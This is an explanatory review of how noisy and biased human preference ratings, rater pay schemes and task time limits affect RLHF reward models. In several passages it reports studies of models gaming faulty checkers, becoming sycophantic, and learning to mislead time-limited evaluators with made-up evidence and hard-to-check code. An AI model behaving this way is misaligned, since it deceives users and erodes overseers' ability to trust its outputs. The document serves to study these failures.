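Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise mattered but its type did not. However, none of the three types they tried favoured a particular kind of answer. One flipped labels at random, another made mistakes more likely on closely matched pairs, and the third added random error to the scores. The conclusion therefore does not extend to a habit that raters share, such as favouring long answers.

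Later experiments found that reward models' accuracy was similarly resilient, but the gap between their scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels at random in Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. The average gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. Accuracy on untouched test comparisons barely fell at first. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, too little to notice in a routine check.

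The swaps were unrelated to length, but the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% were wrong. The reward model seems to have relied more on length, a crude cue, as the labels became a less reliable guide to quality. Random error in the labels can therefore bias the scores, so the distinction between random error and bias is less sharp than in the worked examples.

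Wu also compared errors on easy and difficult pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps changed 40% of the small reward model's choices, compared with 23% when the swaps were made on the pairs with the widest gaps. If hurried raters make most of their errors on close pairs, an overall error rate will understate the effect of those errors on the model.

A systematic error in the ratings can be harmless if it does not favour any feature of the answers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the raters' scale, which the paper treats as a calibration error, did almost no harm to the reward models. The models scored 0.80 on a standard test when a quarter of their labels were random and 0.72 when three-quarters were, where chance is 0.5.

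In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) introduced a rating error that did favour a feature, the name signed at the end of an answer. They added signatures to the answers in a public dataset, using first names that signal gender and race, and had 60 simulated raters vote on pairs of answers. On average, the raters favoured certain names by about 1 point of log-odds, so a typical rater would choose the favoured signature 73% of the time if the answers were otherwise equal. After ordinary DPO, a model that had started out balanced used the favoured kind of name with 96% probability. This is direct evidence that a bias shared by raters can pass into a model and grow during training, although the raters were simulated and the bias was large.

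Reward models fitted to ordinary data also show signs of amplifying bias. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one stylistic feature, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Across the features they studied, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The researchers conclude that standard RLHF magnifies subtle quirks in the training data.

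Experiments outside preference learning suggest which shared errors do the most harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems with a program that checked the answers, and introduced faults into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the model's final performance. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number at the end, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The outcome depended on how easily the model could learn to trigger the error and whether doing so interfered with solving the problem. The checker's initial error rate did not predict it.

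A model can also exploit a rater's preference for length or confidence in any response. An arithmetic checker is very different from a group of raters, though, and a reward model assigns credit more gradually than a checker that only accepts or rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, finds a similar pattern in preference-based training. It also cautions that random errors can lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and the developer penalises drift. That fits the first worked example, since a smaller score gap produces less change under the same drift penalty.

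### Repairs for noise and repairs for bias

Developers have ways of coping with bad labels, and most of the methods assume that errors are random. The simplest correction runs the arithmetic backwards. If a known share e of labels is flipped, then

true share = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Replacing 30% of ratings with coin flips reverses 15% of the labels, and correcting the observed 0.71 with (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 recovers the original 0.80. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) builds a correction for label noise into reward model training.

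In the second example, the same formula changes the recorded 0.42 to 0.39, further from the careful raters' 0.60, because it treats the habit as a real preference that noise has weakened.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, saw a comparable failure in practice. They corrupted Anthropic's labels either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers seemed better. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%. Their own method did better under both kinds of corruption. It gives less weight to a comparison if a small adjustment to the model would sharply narrow the gap between the two answers. But most of the comparisons it played down were sound. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, only 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of comparisons were flipped.

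Hurried raters would probably make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls learning from such noise an open challenge. It estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, but acknowledges that "noise" is ambiguous when the judgments are subjective.

Filtering has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence comparisons helped against some types of random noise, whereas a stronger drift penalty generally did not. But a filter that drops doubtful labels will keep labels that raters give confidently out of habit. A filter that drops raters who disagree with the majority could remove the few who were still reading the answers. Liu and colleagues propose tying raters' bonuses to checks that repeat questions, but a rater who used the same shortcut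 every time would pass.

Rater-specific parameters address the problem more directly. During training, Ferrara and colleagues estimate how strongly each rater favours a declared feature, such as length. A label then counts for less when it agrees with the rater's bias and for more when it goes against it. On the planted signatures, this removed 81 to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had produced. With real raters in a public dataset, it removed about half of the extra length.

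Ferrara and colleagues prove that raters' bias cannot be fully corrected using their votes alone. Suppose three raters favour longer answers by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points, after accounting for every other difference between the answers. Length may be worth nothing, in which case all three are biased. Or it may be worth 1 point, in which case the first rater undervalues it, the second is right and the third overvalues it. The votes would be the same in both cases, so we can use them to work out how the raters differ from one another but not what bias they share.

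Someone therefore has to set the common level from outside. Ferrara and colleagues either keep the starting model's rate of the feature or set a target, and they describe the choice as normative. A developer must also know which feature to declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the model and the first was only partly corrected. A bias towards longer answers is easy to declare because software can count words. It would be much harder to specify a bias towards caution, or towards comforting the user, well enough to remove it.

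A second set of labels can also serve as the outside reference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human labels alongside those of a model judge that may be biased. A developer could similarly compare a small batch of labels from well-paid, unhurried raters with the main dataset. If both groups judged the same comparisons, the difference between their labels would estimate the effect of working conditions, though not any bias the groups shared.

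Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the labels unchanged and subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty would also work against a bias that raters share, but it requires a reliable detector for the unwanted behaviour, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

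### Later stages of training

A bias in one reward model may not carry through to the finished system. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several later steps that could dilute or override it. Developers may train in repeated rounds with different raters, combine several reward models, or add safety training and standing instructions that change how the system responds.

How far later training stages would correct a bias in the ratings depends on what those stages reward. A second round of ratings helps if the new raters have different habits, but much less if the same vendor recruits them to work under the same time limits. Training on problems with checkable answers could correct invented facts, but it doesn't directly settle whether a cautious or a confident reply is better when both are defensible. Standing instructions can hide a tendency without removing it, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk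 want auditors to test models both with and without those instructions. They regard whether a bias persists through successive training stages as an open empirical question.

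## What pay by the task rewards

Biases that raters share do more damage than guesses, and everyone on a project may share the same pay scheme. Companies can pay a piece rate, an hourly wage, or a capped hourly wage, which covers only a set number of minutes per task. They can add a bonus for passing a quality test to any of the three.

### Twenty careful minutes or eight quick ones

Suppose a vendor pays $5 for each accepted comparison. A rater who spends 20 minutes on each one finishes three an hour. If the vendor accepts 98% of them, she earns

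3 × $5 × 0.98 = $14.70 an hour

If she skims instead, she might finish in 8 minutes and have a 90% chance of acceptance:

7.5 × $5 × 0.90 = $33.75 an hour

Rejections alone would remove the advantage of skimming only if the vendor accepted about 39% or less of her skimmed work, because 0.98 × 8/20 = 0.392. The $5 doesn't affect this threshold. Doubling the piece rate would double both hourly figures and increase the skimmer's lead from $19.05 to $38.10.

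Better pay could still encourage care by making the job more worth keeping, but the vendor would have to catch skimmers early. On a 200-hour project, the skimmer earns as much in the first 87 hours as the careful rater earns in all 200.

These numbers are invented, and they apply only if another task is always waiting. If the vendor releases only 15 tasks a day, the careful rater earns $73.50 for five hours and the skimmer $67.50 for two. The skimmer no longer earns more per day, but many people would give up $6 for three free hours.

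The comparison is different under the other pay schemes. The table assumes a wage of $15 an hour and, for schemes that cap paid time, a limit of 12 minutes per task.

| Scheme | Hourly earnings at 20 careful minutes a task | Hourly earnings at 8 skimmed minutes a task |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for each accepted task | $14.70 | $33.75 |
| $15 an hour | $15 | $15 |
| $15 an hour, with 12 paid minutes per task | $9 | $15 |
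| The same cap, with no pay for tasks that run over | $0 | $15 |

Paying raters by the hour removes the reward for speed but doesn't reward care, since a rater can spend 20 minutes on a task and read for only five of them. OpenAI's summarisation project paid raters by the hour and set minimums for speed and agreement.

A time limit on each task brings back the pressure to hurry, mainly on comparisons that take a long time to check. bianet describes a communications freelancer whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task. Workers lost their pay for assignments that ran over. The project's workforce tripled around the same time, so they also had to compete for tasks.

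A bonus can offset the incentive to rush that a piece rate creates, but not if the company pays it task by task. The skimmer finishes two and a half times as many tasks as the careful rater, and so gets proportionally more chances at the bonus. If careful work earned the bonus 90% of the time and skimmed work 36%, both raters would earn the same bonus money per hour, and no bonus would be large enough to close the gap in their hourly pay.

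A weekly bonus avoids this problem but would have to be large. Over 40 hours, a skimmer earns $762 more than a careful rater, who earns only $588 in piece rates. If careful raters passed the weekly test 95% of the time and skimmers 25%, the bonus would have to exceed $1,089 for careful work to pay more. With an hourly wage, both would earn the same base pay, so the bonus would only have to make up for the extra effort.

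### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this work, advertises very different rates depending on the worker's country and credentials. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) lists several, taken from Yale researcher Julián Posada's November 2026 essay for Rest of World. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives the rates Mercor advertises.

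| Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors in the United States, Outlier | up to $180 |
| Swahili in Tanzania, Outlier | up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 |
| Doctors, Mercor | $110–250 |
| Lawyers, Mercor | $60–150 |

The medical and Tagalog jobs are probably different work, though Cook calls them the same in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. Outlier's cardiologists devise complex heart cases, check reports and rank a model's answers, so the gap between $180 and $7.50 reflects qualifications as well as country.

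Two other reports compare pay for similar work. Wired reported in 2025 that people rating Google's AI products earned $28 to $32 an hour if the vendor GlobalLogic had hired them directly, and $18 to $22 if they came through another contractor. Posada cites a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

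Figures from the hiring company Deel are closer to what people receive. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports Deel's finding that 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75 and 6% earned more than $100. The median in the United States was $50 for men and $30 for women, though the figures don't show whether they did the same tasks. Infobae's *Más de 1.000 dólares pagan a humanos al mes para entrenar robots* (2026) reports that average pay in Latin America ranged from about $10 an hour in Colombia to $20 in Argentina. Deel's category includes both basic data labelling and expert feedback.

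What workers earn can be far from the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* summarises a study of 35 European Outlier workers, who earned an average of €1,214 a month. Some made barely €100 and others more than €4,000, partly because they worked different numbers of hours. Many relied on the platform for 70 to 100% of their income.

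Scale AI has also tried guaranteeing a minimum hourly wage. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro describe in *How do platforms pay data workers?* how the company's subsidiary Remotasks offered this wage, along with training, in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021. The company called the programme an experiment. However, Remotasks workers tagged images and transcribed sound, which a vendor can check more easily than a preference.

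### Checking work that has no right answer

A checker can reject a label that calls a stop sign a tree. But when a checker disagrees with a rater who preferred the plainer of two wedding speeches, the rater may have been careless or may just have different taste.

Liu and colleagues express the difficulty in a formula. Let p be the share of careful people who prefer answer A, and q the chance that an expert checker chooses A. The rater judges a share η of her tasks carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. She and the expert then agree with probability

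1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

The table applies the formula to three kinds of comparison, with p and q equal.

| Chance that a careful person chooses A | Agreement if the rater is always careful | If she is careful on 80% of tasks | If she always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.1% | 86.9% | 50% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 51.6% | 50% |

The first row resembles labelling tasks that have right answers. An expert would have to check about 90 tasks to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. In the second row, the expert would have to check about 1,900. On close calls, even a rater who guesses every time is only 2 points behind a conscientious one.

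A better test than simple agreement would need fewer checks, but it could still need hundreds. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of checks for a tester who knows exactly how people divide on every pair, which no real company does. On three of four public datasets, even this tester needed 100 to 500 checks to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth contained mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the company would have to inspect a few hundred of them, and it might as well hire the experts to do the rating.

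Checking raters with repeated comparisons takes fewer comparisons because each rater is compared with herself, so her taste cancels out. If careful raters make the same choice again 95% of the time, about 110 repeats would be enough to tell the same two raters apart.

### Paying raters to agree

A company can also compare raters with one another and pay a bonus when they agree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident answer and 30% a cautious one. A rater in the minority has a 30% chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague if she reports her own preference, and a 70% chance if she reports the majority's. With a $1 bonus, she loses an average of 40 cents a task by answering honestly.

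If half of the minority switch to the majority's answer, the recorded split moves from 70–30 to 85–15. The gap between the two answers' scores in the reward model roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. The agreement rate rises from 58% to about 75%, so the vendor's quality figures improve even though its data record raters' views less accurately.

To earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority, raters only need to guess what the majority will choose. If they expect hurried colleagues to pick the longer answer, they have a reason to pick it too, even if all of them privately prefer the shorter one. A threat to drop raters with low agreement would have the same effect. When a company measures agreement against its own researchers, as OpenAI did, the safest strategy is to guess what the researchers would choose.

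### Bonuses in theory

Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the company, wants careful work but cannot see how careful the agent, here the rater, has been. It can only tie her pay to the results of some checks. In the model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the rater chooses her level of care, η, to maximise

the value of her pay − the cost of her effort

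Liu and colleagues assume that each extra dollar is worth less to the rater than the one before, so she dislikes uncertain pay. They also assume that each step towards perfect care takes at least as much effort as the last, and that the company benefits from more care, with diminishing returns. In their model, the rater turns down any contract that would leave her worse off than her alternatives.

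Liu and colleagues compare two contracts with an ideal in which the company can observe a rater's care directly. One pays a bonus if the rater passes enough of n checks. The other is linear, raising her pay by the same amount for each check she passes. The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract and 1/n under the linear one. If those rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would divide the loss by about 2.4 under the bonus contract and by 4 under the linear one. They also prove that no contract has a better rate than 1/n.

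The pass mark does worse because raters adjust their effort to it. As the number of checks grows, a rater well above the mark can ease off and still be almost certain of the bonus, so her care falls towards the minimum. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend this result to a much wider class of tests. They also see an advantage in the clearer control a pass mark gives a company over how careful raters will be.

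The loss arises because noisy checks make pay uncertain, and the company has to compensate raters for that risk. A rater who cared only about her average pay would need no compensation, and a single check could be enough if the contract could raise or lower her pay as far as necessary. People who get most of their income from one platform probably do mind the risk.

A piece rate appeals to a rater who skims because she can earn more by doing extra tasks. Both models leave this out because they fix the number of tasks, so carelessness saves effort but never raises pay. They also treat carelessness as random noise, so neither covers a rater who picks the longer answer out of habit. The first model also assumes equal care on every comparison, though a real rater would probably take less care on the longest ones.

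### A trial of gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with the others to check whether raters are being careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that its answer should be certain and that it should look like an ordinary task, so that raters can't save their attention for it. They selected suitable comparisons by taking those for which a reward model's predictions had the highest confidence. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences in the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence.

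They tried the method on 90 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same questions with an added line telling them which response to select.

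| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated stronger raters from weaker ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the others. On seven tasks, a gap of 11 points is less than one extra correct answer.

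Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the disguised questions influenced raters' behaviour more. The experiment does not establish this, because the difference between raters who passed and those who failed shows how well a question sorts raters, not whether the prospect of a bonus made anyone more careful. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so there was no comparison group with no bonus or a larger one.

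Raters could reasonably disagree even on the tasks with supposedly clear answers. One prompt asked how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The first response said there was no legal way, and the second mentioned public-domain works and educational use. A careful rater could find the second response equally safe, but the experiment counted only one choice as correct.

Choosing gold questions with a reward model also means paying new raters to agree with an old model. If the old model gives much higher scores to polished or lengthy answers, some of the gold questions may reward raters for choosing those answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend that human experts filter the candidate questions, which would help if the experts did not share the bias. But gold questions need a clear right answer, so they don't check how raters judge comparisons on which reasonable people differ. A rater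 could answer every obvious comparison correctly, collect the bonus, and simply pick the longer answer in the rest.

### Experiments on pay and quality

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied how they paid Mechanical Turk workers to put traffic images in order and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them to take more care. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers who had to complete a quota did better work for less money than those who earned a piece rate.

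Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for good work, also on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses improved quality only on tasks where extra effort produced better results, such as proofreading, and only when they were large enough for workers to notice. The exact standard workers had to reach made less difference. Workers also seemed to treat ordinary pay as partly dependent on quality, since they knew an employer could reject poor work.

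Preference rating combines both kinds of task. Effort helps a rater discover that an air fare is invented or a distance is wrong, so a bonus might improve those choices. The effect of a bonus is less clear when one answer is warmer and the other more direct. More effort might give the rater a firmer view, but there is no correct choice to find.

Mason and Watts found that pay affected the quantity of work, and Ho and colleagues found that it affected accuracy on certain tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues measured accuracy on one-sided preference comparisons but did not vary the pay. None of these experiments measured whether pay changes which of two defensible answers a rater chooses, and none varied raters' pay and then trained a model on their labels.

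Such an experiment need not be expensive. A developer could randomly assign raters to a piece rate or an hourly wage, give both groups the same comparisons, and train one reward model on each set of labels. The developer would need about 4,400 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point shift on comparisons that raters otherwise split evenly, at the usual 5% significance level. At $5 a label, that would cost roughly $44,000. It would cost more if raters within a group resembled one another, because their labels would carry less independent information and the developer would need more of them.

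## What raters do when time is short

A time limit can rush raters however they are paid. Workers have described limits that leave little time to check an answer, and a rater who can't check has to choose on some other basis.

### How many minutes raters get

In 2023, Bloomberg reported that contractors reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes per task (summarised in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*). In one training document, contractors had to judge Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Google told them that they did not need to check facts rigorously.

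Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report of 11 September 2025 on GlobalLogic's raters, who were by then rating Gemini, Bard's successor. One rater began with 30 minutes per task, but six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another did dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. A third, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, first heard that quality mattered more than speed, but a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". A 2026 bianet article describes a freelancer working for a leading AI lab who lost pay for exceeding her time limit, but it doesn't give the limit in minutes.

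All of this comes from workers who chose to speak to reporters. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, rushed ratings at GlobalLogic would distort how Google tests its models more than how it trains them.

A rater comparing two 500-word answers has 1,000 words to read. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult, that takes just over four minutes. A 15-minute timer leaves just under 11 minutes for everything else. Reading takes the same time whatever the timer, so cutting it from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the time for checking by 58%. The table assumes that each answer contains ten claims worth checking, that each check takes a minute, and that the rater spends all the time left after reading on checks.

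| Task timer | Minutes left after reading | Claims checked, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25.8 | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 10.8 | about 11 |
| 10 minutes | 5.8 | about 6 |
| 3 minutes | none, with 280 words unread | 0 |

The three-minute Bard tasks may have involved shorter answers.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon popularised the term "satisficing" for settling on the first acceptable option instead of searching for the best. A satisficing rater might read the first answer, notice nothing wrong, glance at the second and choose the first. She has a reason for her choice, so it isn't random, and colleagues under the same deadline may choose for the same reason.

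Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, expected raters to rely on surface qualities such as fluency because facts take more effort to check. Timings in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) support the point about effort, since raters generally spent longer judging qualities such as accuracy than presentation. They also gave high ratings faster than low ones, partly because they had to point out specific problems when they marked an answer down, but the pattern also held among ratings that needed no explanation. A deadline may therefore put more pressure on a rater who finds fault than on one who approves.

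Length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user are all visible without checking a single claim.

### Longer and more formatted answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of answer length. The researchers ran RLHF on three sets of preferences, one of which, WebGPT, came from human raters comparing long answers to questions. Training on WebGPT lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer answers accounted for 98% of the improvement in score, and only 2% remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

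They then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone, up to a target. The resulting answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged the answers, and they may favour length themselves.

Raters chose longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the reward model's scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels so that longer answers had no overall advantage, the correlation almost vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length from the raters' choices.

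*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still finds a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in human choices. Reward models now vary more in how they treat length. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model chose the longest of five answers on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. Developers had curated some models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, which could leave a model preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones.

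Raters may also have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. It also warns that removing one bias can redirect training towards another, so correcting for length may produce a model that sounds too confident.

There is less evidence about formatting, partly because longer answers often have more headings and lists. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. To test reward models, it used cases where the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. Length and formatting evidently don't always sway people, but Arena voters have no task timer.

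### A confident tone

To study tone, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

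Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured. Inattention seems unlikely to explain the missed errors. In an earlier part of the study, raters marked down answers to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time, yet factual errors lowered the scores they gave much less than refusals did.

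The evidence that training made models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. *Reward Bias Substitution* still lists overconfidence among the biases of current reward models.

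### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then used those features to predict the raters' choices. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier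 evidence on RLHF and sycophancy as mostly observational, and say the effects of the reward model and the optimisation method are hard to separate.

A larger analysis from Meta narrows the claim about raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model grade how valid users' claims were and how far each answer endorsed them. On a test set, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

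| User's claim | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Anthropic's raters favoured agreement much more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, shows almost no overall preference for or against agreement. Arena voters, who were ordinary users with no vendor setting their pace, had the strongest preference for unwarranted agreement. This bias evidently doesn't require deadlines, and the datasets can't show whether deadlines make it worse.

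Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to raters. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### Three minutes to judge a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge, under time limits, answers a model gave before and after training. On one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right, though reading the whole passage at 240 words a minute would take nearly 16 minutes. On the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

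The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. All earned more for correct decisions. Reading evaluators, for example, earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a solution if it passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests.

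| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 points more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models'. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent 558 seconds, up from 540. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some incorrect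 programs passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

Wen and colleagues gave all evaluators the same time limit before and after RLHF, so the rise in errors measures the effect of training, not of the deadline. The evaluators' verdicts played no part in training the models. The judgments behind the first reward model came from people who had no time limit, so hurried labels can't explain why the model trained with it became more misleading.

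Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they couldn't check the answers. The model being trained therefore had little to learn except how to sound right.

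The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and some smaller changes, and they gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two settings, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the missing information as a feature of realistic human evaluation. This is partly right, since a rater with three minutes and a long passage can't read most of the evidence either. But she can look up some of it, which the reward models could not do. When Chandna's team also tried the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so missing text alone doesn't reproduce the original result.

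### Experiments that vary the time

Few experiments have varied how much time people get to make a judgment. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people given enough time evaluated relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than people given too little. The published statistics imply that time explained about 6% of the variation in overall evaluation scores after accounting for other factors. The task was a critical-thinking exercise, so it only partly resembles comparing a chatbot's answers.

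Time pressure may also change verdicts on questions where neither answer is plainly wrong. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those under time pressure relied more on the rule's purpose, while those forced to wait relied more on its wording. If a park bans vehicles, for instance, someone relying on the ban's purpose might excuse an ambulance, and someone relying on its wording might not. The people who had to wait also had to justify their answers in writing, which could account for some of the difference. If raters apply guidelines the same way, a shorter timer could change which defensible answer they choose.

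Other researchers measure how long people take without limiting it. People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) use this pattern to learn more from each choice. Both draw on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. In its simplest form, with threshold a and evidence favouring the better option at an average rate v,

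P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A stronger preference, meaning a larger v, produces quicker and more consistent choices. A deadline can be represented as a lower threshold. Halving the threshold of a rater who picks the better answer 80% of the time lowers that figure to 67% and cuts her average time by 72%. The better answer still wins, so in this model haste causes only random error.

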